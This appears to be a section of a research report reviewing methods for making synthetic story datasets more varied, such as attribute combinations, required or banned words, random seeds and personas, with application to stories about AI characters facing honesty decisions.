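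Planning is harder when some attributes make no sense together, because the list can't include those pairs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) is part of a line of research on building short lists under such restrictions.

### Early evidence from attributed prompts

Combining attributes was an established method before anyone used it for stories about AI. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, used ChatGPT to write training examples for programs that sort texts by topic. A simple prompt specified only the topic of a news article. Their attributed prompt, AttrPrompt, also specified a subtopic, location, style and length. Ten subtopics, six locations, five styles and two lengths gave 600 combinations per topic.

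On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between texts on the same topic fell from 0.57 to 0.47 for news articles and from 0.82 to 0.47 for Reddit posts. Real texts were still more varied, at 0.36 and 0.26. News articles on different topics became slightly more alike, from 0.10 to 0.16, perhaps because every topic used the same pool of locations and styles.

The variety also raised the accuracy of programs trained on the texts, from 75.5% to 81.3% for news and from 53.5% to 63.3% for Reddit posts. Attributed prompts matched the simple prompt's full-budget results with 5% of the budget. Fixing one attribute and varying the rest usually lowered accuracy. Combining the best single value of each attribute into one fixed prompt worked much worse than random combinations.

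Yu and colleagues also used a form of conditional sampling. Each topic had its own subtopics, and ChatGPT removed any that also fitted a similar topic. This raised accuracy on product reviews from 61.7% to 66.1%. These results are for sorting texts by topic, which is very different from learning how an AI character behaves.

### Fables and children's stories

Fables are closer to the stories this report covers, because each one contains a choice and a moral. For *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) generated three million fables from a template with six slots: character, trait, setting, conflict, resolution and moral. Each slot had 100 possible values, giving a trillion possible prompts. By the formula above, only four or five pairs of prompts should match by chance. The researchers still removed duplicates, and they also reduced overly common pairings of conflict and moral and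 balanced how often each value appeared.

The themes were still narrow. A keyword search of 5,000 fables found friendship in 83.0%, wisdom in 62.9% and kindness in 61.7%, despite the 100 different morals. A keyword can turn up in a story about something else, so these figures probably overstate the repetition. The researchers also report no near-duplicates in a sample of 440 fables, but the average vocabulary overlap they give, 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1, is implausibly low. Two 325-word stories in simple English would share far more than that through words such as "the" and "was".

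They also measured the share of distinct words and phrases within each fable. A story can score well on this even if thousands of others have the same plot.

In *Scaling Synthetic Fable Generation to 3 Million Stories*, a blog post about the project, Nadăș reports that some models worked the moral into the plot, while others added it as a last sentence regardless of what the story was about. The models also reinterpreted the requested character or setting in roughly 5% to 10% of fables. A generator could similarly add a principle about AI honesty to the end of a story in which the AI loses nothing by being honest.

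*Multilingual TinyStories* (Halder and Mukherjee, 2026) used about 50 characters, 40 settings, 50 objects or problems and 30 themes, which gives about three million possible prompts. The collection has 132,942 stories in 17 Indian languages, but only about 85,600 are original. The rest, in ten of the languages, are translations of the Gujarati stories.

Halder and Mukherjee measured the share of distinct word sequences and the similarity of embeddings in each language. Average similarity among the translations ranged from 0.15 in Assamese to 0.38 in Santali, although the stories came from the same source, so the measure evidently depends a lot on the language. Neither this project nor the fable project compared its collection with unseeded stories from the same generator, so we can't tell from their figures how much variety the slots added.

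### SimpleStories

In the most detailed study of seeded stories, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) set out to improve on TinyStories, Eldan and Li's collection for small children. They found "Once upon a time" in 59% of its stories. Their replacement has about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese, and they compared the English ones with TinyStories.

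TinyStories varied its prompts mainly through required words, while SimpleStories varied them at several levels, from the subject to the grammar. SimpleStories also used GPT-4o-mini to identify the theme, topic, style and narrative feature of 200 generated stories, choosing from the full list of options.

| Attribute | Pool size | Example values | Stories that use it | Correctly identified | Expected from guessing |
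|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | 63 | Honesty; betrayal | All | 22.5% | 1.6% |
| Topic | 48 | Pirates; robots and technology | All | 49.0% | 2.1% |
| Style | 23 | Noir; playful | All | 14.5% | 4.3% |
| Narrative feature | 26 | Inner monologue; a twist ending | All | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| Grammar feature | 31 | Future tense; indirect speech | 50% | Not tested | – |
| Author persona | 23 | A pedant; someone curious | 33% | Not tested | – |

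The four attributes used in every prompt allow about 1.8 million combinations, and the two optional ones raise this to about 1.4 billion. One prompt also produced several stories at once, for example twelve of two paragraphs each, with an instruction to make them as different as possible. Each story had to begin with a given part of speech and, where possible, a given letter.

A reader can apparently identify a story's topic much more easily than its style or structure. Some of the errors come from the lists, since "playful" and "lighthearted" are hard to tell apart, as are "a nested structure" and "a story within a story". Finke and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound. Simple classifiers did considerably better using the internal activity of small models trained on the stories, so the attributes had left more traces than the judge detected. But a reader clearly wouldn't recognise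 all 23 styles in the pool.

SimpleStories was more varied on every measure the researchers report:

- **Phrases:** The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories. The collection also compresses less well and repeats fewer word sequences.
- **Grammar:** Every TinyStories story in the test contained at least one of that collection's 100 most common grammatical patterns. For SimpleStories the share was 88.9%.
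- **Content and style:** GPT-4o-mini read 200 sets of four stories and rated SimpleStories as much more diverse in both, and about equally simple.

New patterns replaced some of the old ones. Characters often "felt a spark of" or "felt a rush of" something, and the names Mia, Leo and Samuel came up repeatedly.

The comparison can't show which attribute helped, because Finke and colleagues changed the attributes, the rule for opening words and the generator together, and did not test versions with one attribute removed. They credit their prompting procedure, which included the opening rule, with removing the near-identical first sentences that had produced the most common phrases in TinyStories.

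The researchers also trained small models, with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters, on the new stories and had a GPT model score the stories these models wrote. The new models beat a TinyStories model with 68 million parameters on originality, coherence and overall quality, while the older model's grammar was nearly as good as the best new model's. But the new models also used a custom tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. With the same stories and model design, the custom tokenizer added 26.7 points out of 100 for coherence and 27.5 for quality. The researchers did not build one for TinyStories, so the comparison is weak evidence that varied stories train better models.

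A separate test showed the effect of repetition more directly. The researchers trained a one-layer model on each collection and examined which tokens each model had learned to put next to each other. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the beginning of a text to the word "once". In the SimpleStories model, the strongest links mostly joined parts of a single word.

These stories are rarely about AI. If the program drew themes and topics evenly, about 660 of the two million English stories would combine honesty with robots and technology. Even in those, the prompt doesn't require the robot to be the honest character.

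## What do required, random and banned words change?

A required word is about the simplest kind of seed. Some projects instead list words, usually names, that the story must not contain. Nearly all the evidence on both methods comes from children's stories, general fiction or simple lists, and very little comes from stories about AI characters.

### TinyStories

The best-known use of required words is TinyStories, which Eldan and Li created in 2023 to train very small models. They collected about 1,500 words that a child of three or four would know and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each prompt required one random word of each kind, which allows at most 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million triples, if the three lists are equally long. Each prompt also required a random selection of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. A related version of the collection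 lists six features, which allow 64 selections and therefore up to about 8 billion prompts.

One sample prompt in TinyStories requires the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", along with dialogue and a bad ending. In GPT-3.5's story, a girl called Lily decorates her room in an ancient house. Thunder frightens her, her mother comforts her, and then the house shakes and the roof falls on the decorations.

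Eldan and Li write that the required words made the collection much more varied, but they did not generate a comparison set without them. Their evidence against copying mostly concerns the small models they trained on the stories. They cut off 100 stories after about 40% of the text, had the models write new endings, and counted shared word sequences. The new endings had little in common with the original ones, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training stories.

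Such counts can miss a repeated plot. In one TinyStories story, a boy keeps pointing a noisy toy laser at a girl's doll although she tells him to stop. Eldan and Li had a model write a new ending for it, then searched the collection for the story with the most similar wording. They found one in which a boy keeps blowing a noisy horn while a girl combs her doll's hair, although she tells him to stop. Only 29% of the word pairs in the new ending occur in the horn story, but the laser and horn stories, both from TinyStories, describe nearly the same quarrel. Eldan and Li say they can't rule out that their models reuse plots with the details changed, because it is hard to define what makes a plot new.

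Later researchers also found that the collection's wording was repetitive beyond the frequent "Once upon a time". Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, rebuilt TinyStories with a different generator, Llama-3.1-8B. They made one version with the children's words and another with advanced vocabulary from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. They also used the advanced words for history summaries, sports articles and news. In samples of 100 million tokens, every version had far fewer distinct word sequences than ordinary web text.

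Harder words therefore made the stories harder to read but left them repetitive. The template is a likely cause of the repetition, since it was the same for every prompt within a version. Web text is a demanding comparison, though, because it includes many kinds of documents. A collection of short stories by human authors would probably also have fewer distinct sequences than the web.

Short word lists can also cause exact repeats. In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) used about 300 words of each kind, enough for 27 million triples in each of three Indian languages. Their software removed about 37,500 duplicate prompts from a target of three million. To reduce repetition, they also asked for general features instead of specific story elements.

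### How much of the story a word changes

A generator reads the whole prompt before it writes the first token, so a required word can influence the premise. The premise matters because early choices narrow the rest of the story. A word that a program adds to a finished story, like the names in the experiment with blanks, can't influence the premise.

But a single mention of a required word satisfies the instruction. Another TinyStories prompt required "disagree", "network" and "beautiful". In the story, two children disagree about whether to make their sandcastle tall or wide, which gives the plot its conflict. "Network" appears only when the children notice ants digging a network of tunnels, and the ants don't affect the rest of the story.

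Features such as a bad ending probably change the plot more reliably than words do. In the story about Lily, the bad ending meant that something had to go wrong and not be put right, while the word "ancient" only had to describe the house.

Requiring the same three words still leaves most of the story open. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), researchers had a model write a five-sentence story containing three given words, then told it they did not like the story and asked for a more creative one with the same words.

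This example is invented, not the output of a model. Suppose a generator's usual story is about an AI that checks prescriptions in a village pharmacy. The AI discovers that it approved a wrong dose the night before, sees that nobody has noticed, and tells the pharmacist. The project then adds three required words to the prompt.

| Required words | Resulting story | Surface details | Plot | Decision point |
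|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, umbrella, yellow | A customer folds a yellow umbrella by the door while the AI tells the pharmacist about the wrong dose. | Changed | Same | Same |
| Flood, cellar, muddy | A river floods the cellar and ruins the paper records. While helping to rebuild them from muddy pages, the AI restores the entry that reveals its mistake. | Changed | Changed | Same |
| Promise, widow, frightened | A frightened widow asks the AI to promise that a missed dose did not kill her husband. The AI does not know, and says so gently. | Changed | Changed | Changed |

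The wording changes in all three stories. In the first two, the AI has to decide whether to reveal a mistake that nobody would discover. In the third, it faces a different temptation, to comfort someone with a lie.

The third set of words has this effect because it suggests a person who wants something from the AI. A list of verbs such as "promise", "blame", "hide" and "forgive" might vary the AI's decision more than a list of household objects would. But a generator could still use the verb in a detail that doesn't affect the decision, such as the widow promising to return an umbrella. The prompt could prevent this by requiring that the word matter to the decision. Neither idea appears to have been tested on stories about AI characters.

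### Randomness in the prompt

Temperature adds randomness when the model draws each token, while a random word adds it to the prompt, from which the model calculates all the probabilities. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that randomness in the prompt may work better when a text needs a plan.

They illustrate this with a riddle: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing the shoes and the spies. Many stories about integrity need similar planning. If an AI confesses to a mistake at the end, the mistake has to happen earlier.

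The probability of a text s can be written as a sum over possible plans z:

p(s) = Σ p(z) × p(s | z)

Here p(z) is the probability of a plan, and p(s | z) is the probability of the text given that plan. Nagarajan and colleagues speculate that without a seed, the model has to work out at every step which tokens would suit each of the many plans it could still be following, whereas a random seed lets it settle on one plan and calculate only the tokens that fit. They also speculate that the seed may help the model make several connected decisions in advance.

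To test the idea, they designed four small tasks, none of which involved stories. In one, the model had to list connections between numbered points, in scrambled order, so that the connections joined up into a circle. The researchers counted two lists as the same if the connections fitted together in the same way, even when the numbers were different. They compare this to stories that have different characters but the same plot. The score was

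number of distinct, valid outputs that were not in the training data / total number of outputs

The researchers put a random string of characters before each training example and later prompted the model with new random strings, a method they call *seed-conditioning*. The trained models produced varied answers even when the software always chose the highest-scoring token, which would normally give the same answer every time. Longer strings worked better. Without seeds, a model with two billion parameters scored close to zero, even with random token sampling.

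The strings were unrelated to the examples they accompanied, and Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand why the models could use them. They also don't know whether the method would work on realistic text. For a smaller model, the strings' advantage over temperature on two of the tasks depended on a common setting that limits each draw to the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

Seed-conditioning also requires special training, which the generators in most story projects have not had. The results are a reason to try randomness in the prompt, but they don't show that a random string would help an ordinary model write more varied stories.

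### Random words and strings without special training

In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested random words on ordinary models. They had a language model write requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", then removed duplicates and weak ones by hand, leaving 100. They sent each request 100 times, with or without an unrelated word or sentence in front. Each request produced about 1,000 answers, many of them repeats. The table gives the median number of different answers per request.

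| Model | No addition | Random word | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |

The smallest model gained a lot, and the others much less. Some requests have few possible answers, such as the names of Shakespeare's plays, which limits how far the numbers can rise. In a similar test on the smallest model, ten random words worked no better than one. The researchers also tried meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc", but they report identical figures for these and for random words, so one set may be a copying error.

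These prompts didn't require the model to use the extra word. Story prompts usually do, which should make the effect stronger. But a list of actors has no plot, so the test can't show whether a random word would change a story's plot.

A random token can have a large effect when the model has no other instructions. *Moir* (2026), a method for changing facts that a model has learned, relies on text that the model generates without a prompt. More than 52% of these texts from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct began with the marker that opens an assistant's turn in a chat. After the researchers put one random token in front, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66% of texts. A story prompt already contains instructions, so adding a random token would probably change much less.

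Other researchers tell the model what to do with a random string. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model writes the string itself and uses it to make arbitrary choices. The paper compares this with supplying a different string in each prompt and with giving the model a tool that returns random values. The prompts in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also tell the model to base its choices on a string, and to use all of the string's content.

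Random words seem suited to introducing new ideas, and random strings to varying which of its usual ideas a model uses. A word like "widow" can suggest a character or situation that the model would not otherwise have written about. A string has no meaning, so if a model can generate only three ways for an AI to be tempted, a string might make it use all three equally often, but it wouldn't supply a fourth. A project that already has a list of temptations has little need for a string, since a program can draw from the list directly.

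### Names that keep coming back

Bans usually target names, the most noticeable kind of repetition. In one of their drafting prompts, Kutasov and colleagues tell Claude never to use common names and list seven to avoid as either first names or surnames: Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. The introductory text also asks for unusual, memorable names. The researchers give repetition as the reason for the ban but do not report how well it worked.

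Models also often use names that are not on the list above. In the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. The most common names depend on the model and the kind of character, so a list compiled for one project may be of little use to another.

Some names also tend to appear together. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a study of these sets, which its researchers call "correlated character ensembles". Users had already noticed that ChatGPT often names a software developer Marcus Chen. Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova recur in Gemini's output, and Elara Voss recurs in ChatGPT's. If a ban removes one name from a set, the others can still appear.

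The only evidence about names in stories with AI characters is informal. *The Eleanor Chen Effect*, a short web report, examines ten stories about AI and grief. Two star a grieving Dr. Eleanor Chen, with an AI called ARIA in one and ECHO in the other. A third features a Sarah Chen. Ten stories are too few to establish how common these names are, but they are a reason to check the AI characters' names as well as the human characters'.

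### What happens after a ban

A ban can simply promote the next most common name. If the model keeps its other preferences, the probability of each remaining name w becomes

p(w) / (1 − p(banned))

where p(banned) is the combined probability of the banned names. Suppose a generator calls its engineer Chen in 40% of stories, Okafor in 20%, Voss in 10%, and each of 30 other names in 1%.

| Banned names | Most common name | Its share | Chance that two stories share a name |
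|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chen | 40% | 21.3% |
| Chen | Okafor | 33.3% | 14.7% |
| Chen, Okafor and Voss | None (30 names tie) | 3.3% | 3.3% |

In this invented example, banning only the favourite name creates a new favourite that is almost as common. The ban works well once it covers all the unusually common names. A project can find them by generating a test batch, counting the names, banning the most frequent and counting again in a new batch.

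Real models do respond to a list of specific banned names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested two kinds of ban on 20 models. Forbidding the 20 most common names reduced their measure of repetition by a statistically significant 0.051. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names increased it by 0.011, which could be due to chance, and repetition rose in 13 of the models.

They suggest that mentioning what to avoid may make it more likely. That is hard to reconcile with the success of the specific ban, which mentions every forbidden name. A simpler explanation is that the model writes each story without seeing the others, so it has no information about which names it overuses. It may choose "Elara" as an original name even after using it in thousands of separate stories.

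Letting the model reason before it answers did not solve the problem either. In four model families, the reasoning versions used overly common names 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points more often. Filling in the names with a program remained the most effective method, so a project may do better to draw each name from a long list than to keep banning more names.

Banning a plot is harder, because a plot has no exact wording to forbid. D K and Hatzel tried the broadest version of such a ban. Several models took turns writing stories, and each was shown every model's earlier stories and told to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to one another, but overall variety hardly improved. The stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled stories by people. The method would also be hard to use for a large collection, because a prompt can't hold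 tens of thousands of stories.

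## Do personas make the stories more varied?

A persona such as "a night-shift pharmacist who distrusts computers" adds a job, a workplace and an attitude to the prompt, so it could influence more of the story than a required word would. In tests on general writing tasks, personas have usually made a model's output more varied. The size of the effect depended on the model, the choice of personas and the measure of variety. No published study appears to have tested whether personas make an AI character's decisions more varied.

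### Persona Hub

Many projects take their personas from Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion short descriptions of people. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built it because a list of topics is hard to complete outside a narrow field. Almost any request can include a persona, so one list could serve them all. The method has four steps:

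1. Derive personas from web text. The researchers showed a model a piece of text and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on giving injections to children, for example, led to a paediatric nurse.
2. Derive personas from other personas. The model named people with a close relationship to each persona, and the researchers repeated this six times. The nurse led to a child with a chronic illness, someone who seldom appears as a reader or writer of web pages.
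3. Remove near-copies. The researchers compared the words of the descriptions and then their embeddings, and discarded personas whose similarity exceeded 0.9.
4. Insert one persona into each prompt, for instance by asking for a maths problem "with the following persona".

A similarity limit of 0.9 removes only personas that are almost identical. Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter limit, such as 0.5, for projects that need variety more than quantity. A stricter limit would suit most story collections, since even 40,000 stories need only a tiny fraction of a billion personas.

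Their own evidence is mostly about mathematics. They took 100 pairs of personas at each of three similarity levels (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and had a model write one maths problem per persona at temperature 0. Similar personas led to similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. Even personas with a similarity of 0.9 mostly gave problems with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.75.

At temperature 0, a prompt without a persona should give the same problem every time, so the test shows only that personas are better than no variation. They might be no better than a list of topics. The problems also became more alike when the prompt required them to be about finance and probability. A template for stories about an honest AI restricts the subject in much the same way.

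Ge and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1.07 million of the problems. It scored 64.9% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 49.6% for the developer's own assistant version of the same model. GPT-4o wrote the solutions, so much of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model. The samples they released include logic puzzles, articles and game characters, but no short stories.

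### Detailed and short personas

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether detailed personas make a model's wording more varied, and whether the detail matters. They used 100 creative-writing prompts that people had also answered, and 100 personas from Persona Hub. They made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager".

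The main test used Llama-3.3-70B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, both at temperature 1. Each model answered every prompt without a persona, with each detailed persona, and with each short one. To calculate the scores, the researchers assigned a random persona to each prompt, measured the 100 answers together, and averaged the results over many such assignments.

| Author of the answers | Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | Compression ratio of grammar (lower) | Distinct word sequences (higher) | Repeated long sequences (lower) | Embedding-based similarity (lower) |
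|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek, no persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, short persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, detailed persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama, no persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama, short persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Llama, detailed persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |

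Personas made DeepSeek's wording more varied on four of the five measures. With personas, Llama's answers compressed less well, which indicates more variety, but they repeated long sequences more often. Detailed personas did about as well as short ones with both models, so writing longer descriptions adds little variety of wording.

Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas help larger models more. DeepSeek improved the most overall, and only its scores matched or beat the human ones. But the three Llama models they tested don't show the same trend. Personas lowered the compression ratio by 0.12 for the 1B model, 0.14 for the 8B model, and only 0.06 for the 70B model. DeepSeek's advantage could come from a difference other than size.

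Limiting length often helped as much as adding a persona. When the researchers told the models to write no more than the human author had, Llama-70B's compression ratio fell from 2.77 to 2.57 without any persona. Some of the apparent repetition in model output therefore comes from its length, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

The test's 100 prompts ranged from day trips near San Francisco to an abduction by aliens, so the answers would have varied even without personas. A story project instead keeps the same request and changes the persona, which should make the persona's effect easier to see.

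Adding detail to the personas barely affected the average scores, but scores like these can miss a change in what happens. In the alien prompt, the narrator returns to Earth able to solve any problem. When the persona is "an academic", DeepSeek's narrator sends the alien knowledge out for peer review, but when it is an academic who studies historical clothing, the narrator sets out to end fast fashion.

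Personas can also change the wording without changing the content. When asked for day trips near San Francisco, Llama-70B recommended Palm Springs, a desert resort hundreds of miles away, whether it was given no persona, the PR manager persona or the detailed PR manager persona.

Kambhatla and colleagues also used embeddings to compare the content of DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt with a detailed and a short persona. The average similarity was 0.79, and it tended to be higher for longer prompts, with a correlation of 0.36. They conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. The correlation is weak support for such a general claim, but it is a reason for caution because templates for stories about AI characters can be very long, and some contain an entire constitution.

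### Tests with fiction and repeated requests

The nearest test to stories about AI characters used very short fiction. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, took three prompts from a Reddit writing forum, including one for a 100-word story about a parachute that won't open. They compared 87 stories by people with 50 stories per prompt from each of three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their score is

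ρ = (1 − average similarity of the model's stories) / (1 − average similarity of the human stories)

where similarity comes from embeddings and runs from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the model's stories are as varied as the human ones. Without personas, the three models scored between 0.37 and 0.49.

Azad and Baten then used 32 personality profiles, one for each combination of high and low values on five standard traits. The profiles raised all three models' scores on stories. They also helped in five of six tests on slogans and on unusual uses for objects. The largest gain was for slogans, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.18 to about 0.93.

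This is good evidence that personas make short fiction more varied, but it doesn't show which parts of the stories change. The researchers also scored plot summaries, and the models reached 0.51 to 0.59, but only for stories written without personas. The personas may therefore have changed the plots, or only the style and setting.

Personas also make answers more varied when a model responds to the same request many times. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended requests from Gemma 4 31B. Random personas lowered the average similarity of the answers from 0.946 to 0.864, and a set designed to contain very different people lowered it to 0.798. They estimated that the effective number of different answers rose from 1.4 to 2.2 with random personas and to 2.8 with the designed set.

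### Typical people and unusual people

The last result suggests that a project should choose its personas as a set. Moon and colleagues compared two ways to do this. One picks personas so that nearly everyone in the pool resembles somebody in the set. The other picks the set S whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible:

maximise the smallest distance d(p, q) between any two personas p and q in S

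The first method gives a representative set of personas, and the second gives outliers. The outliers led to more varied answers in all 12 comparisons. Moon and colleagues also had a model rewrite personas to make them more unusual, which produced the best results in the paragraph above. On a task about unusual uses for objects, the rewritten personas reduced the average usefulness of the ideas by about 5%.

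The tests used small sets of personas. A project that needs thousands will have to include many ordinary people, so the advantage of choosing outliers would probably shrink.

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the program that writes the personas. The program receives a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and usually two or three traits that matter there. It first assigns each of 25 people a position on each trait, then writes a full description of each person. This resembles drawing attributes from lists, except that the program chooses the combinations so that they are spread out.

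The researchers improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. A second model played each persona and answered a questionnaire about the traits. A version of the program scored well if its personas' answers covered the whole range, including rare combinations. After 500 rounds, the researchers compared the best version with other sources of personas.

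| Source of personas | Coverage of possible answers on new questionnaires | Coverage of real people's answers to a personality test |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 0.82 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron-Personas, based on census data | 0.73 | 51.5% |
| Prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity | 0.65 | 54.1% |
| Invented life histories | 0.49 | 44.0% |
| Names only | 0.44 | 28.1% |

Unusual personas can still be realistic. Three models rated 93.0% to 99.2% of 1,000 evolved personas as realistic, and 98% of the personas gave answers within the range of real people's answers.

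Paglieri and colleagues also placed the personas in a scene involving a conflict after a car crash. Personas from the other sources stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. The evolved personas reacted in more varied ways, including with open anger. The researchers judged this by reading the responses, so it is weaker evidence than the questionnaire scores. It is still the most relevant finding for stories because it concerns what characters do under pressure.

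Nemotron-Personas is designed instead to resemble a real population. Greco and colleagues describe how NVIDIA makes the American version. A statistical model based on census tables draws facts that fit together, such as age, education and location. A language model turns these facts and a set of personality traits into a profile, then writes several personas from it. The resulting one million records cover more than 560 occupations, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) counts them as six million personas. When the researchers had a language model invent the people without census data, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages.

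Census data prevents a pool of personas from filling up with young software engineers, for example, but it includes rare kinds of people only as often as they occur in the population. If one person in 100 would press an AI to falsify a record, a representative sample of 1,000 personas includes only about ten such people. A collection of stories about integrity needs many more, so covering the range of people seems a better goal than matching the population. A project could combine the two by taking jobs and places from census-based personas and motives from a separate list.

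### Bias in personas that models write

Personas that models write also tend to be too pleasant. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of persona with increasing amounts of model-written text. The first kind gave only facts from census data, such as age, sex, race and state. For the second, a model added facts such as occupation and income. For the third, it added opinions and hobbies, and for the fourth, it wrote a free description.

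The descriptions became more positive as the model wrote more. The free descriptions used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and largely left out hardship.

The bias also affected the personas' choices. Li and colleagues had models answer as these people in simulated American elections. With Llama 3.1 70B, the simplest personas came closest to the actual 2024 result, while the Democratic candidate won every state when the personas had free descriptions. Most of the models they tested leaned the same way, but Yi-34B leaned right. Personas with free descriptions also favoured expensive, environmentally friendly cars and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

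A pool of mostly proud, contented personas is a problem for a story collection too, even though it doesn't have to predict elections, because such people give the AI characters little temptation. Stories about integrity need people who are frightened, resentful, dishonest or about to lose their jobs. If a model writes the personas, the project should probably specify such circumstances itself.

Other researchers try to make personas more realistic. *Synthia* (2025) bases personas on people's social media posts, and reports that the personas' opinions match those of real populations more closely. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises existing personas as shallow and adds far more detail. On a personality test, its simulated citizens were 17% closer to real data than those a model simulated without this method. These results are compatible with Kambhatla and colleagues' results, since detail can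 make a persona more accurate without making the wording of a collection more varied.

### Four places for a persona

A persona can be assigned to at least four figures in a story about an AI: the implied author (the person who seems to have written the story), the narrator, the human who deals with the AI, and the AI itself. Nobody appears to have compared these options, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on evidence from other tasks.

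In this invented example, an AI steering a ferry scrapes a mooring at night, and nobody notices. The persona is a harbour inspector two weeks from retirement who wants no more paperwork.

| Place of the persona | Resulting story | Decision point |
|---|---|---|
| Implied author | A dry story, full of accurate detail about harbours, in which the AI reports the scrape | Same |
| Narrator | The inspector finds the AI's report on his desk and wonders why it bothered | Same, but seen from outside |
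| Human who deals with the AI | The inspector asks the AI to leave the scrape out of the log | Changed: someone asks the AI to hide the mistake |
| The AI | The AI hates paperwork and keeps putting off its report | Changed: the temptation comes from the AI's own character |

**The implied author** is the easiest place to put a persona, because the persona can go in front of any prompt. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), for example, prompts the model to approach a short story from a persona's perspective. An author persona should change the story's vocabulary, its subject knowledge and the details it emphasizes. It might also change which choices the story presents as difficult, since a judge and a nurse may worry about different kinds of dishonesty. But the prompt doesn't require this, so the generator could write its usual plot in a new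 voice.

The narrator determines what the reader learns about the AI's decision. A colleague who distrusts the AI can report what it did but has to guess why, while an AI narrator can explain its own reasons. Changing the narrator can therefore vary how the story presents integrity even when the AI makes the same choice.

Varying **the human who deals with the AI** seems the most promising way to vary the decision point, because this person can create the temptation. Most Persona Hub descriptions give a job or an interest, but not what the person wants from an AI. Ge and colleagues have a prompt that could fill this gap by asking a model to guess what request a given persona would make to an AI assistant. A story project could instead ask for a request that the AI should refuse.

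Persona-based requests might still be repetitive. Kambhatla and colleagues compared two collections of them with two collections that people wrote, and the persona-based requests were less varied on all five measures.

A persona may also help a generator write people who behave badly, which Hyperstition found difficult. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), models wrote harmful comments for online discussions. Personas made both the wording and the kinds of harm more varied. They particularly helped GPT-4o, which without them tended to refuse and produced little variety.

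**The AI itself** is the riskiest character to give a persona, because a persona can change its values as well as its manner. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) had two small models judge whether 571 online posts were toxic. Each model ran with 1,000 Persona Hub personas, and 1,000 times without one. Agreement with human judges varied far more between personas than between the runs without them. Selected personas kept almost the same ranking when the test was repeated 30 times. The personas had consistently changed what the models judged to be offensive, even though most such descriptions don't mention offensive language.

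Models also tend to act on the traits in a persona. *MatrAIx* reports a controlled study of 400 trials in which simulated people showed an assigned behaviour, or correctly held it back, 91.5% of the time. An AI character with the persona of a ruthless salesman could therefore deceive a customer, even if another line of the template calls for honesty. The generator might instead drop the persona to keep the character honest, and then the story loses the variety the persona was meant to add.

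A safer design puts the AI's values in the fixed part of the template and lets the persona set only its job, knowledge and way of speaking. Hyperstition similarly varied its beings' roles but kept their commitment to good values constant. The separation can't be complete, because some ways of speaking affect conduct. For example, an "eager to please" AI has more reason than a blunt one to tell a frightened patient a comforting lie.

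## Do genre, setting and narrator change what happens in a story?

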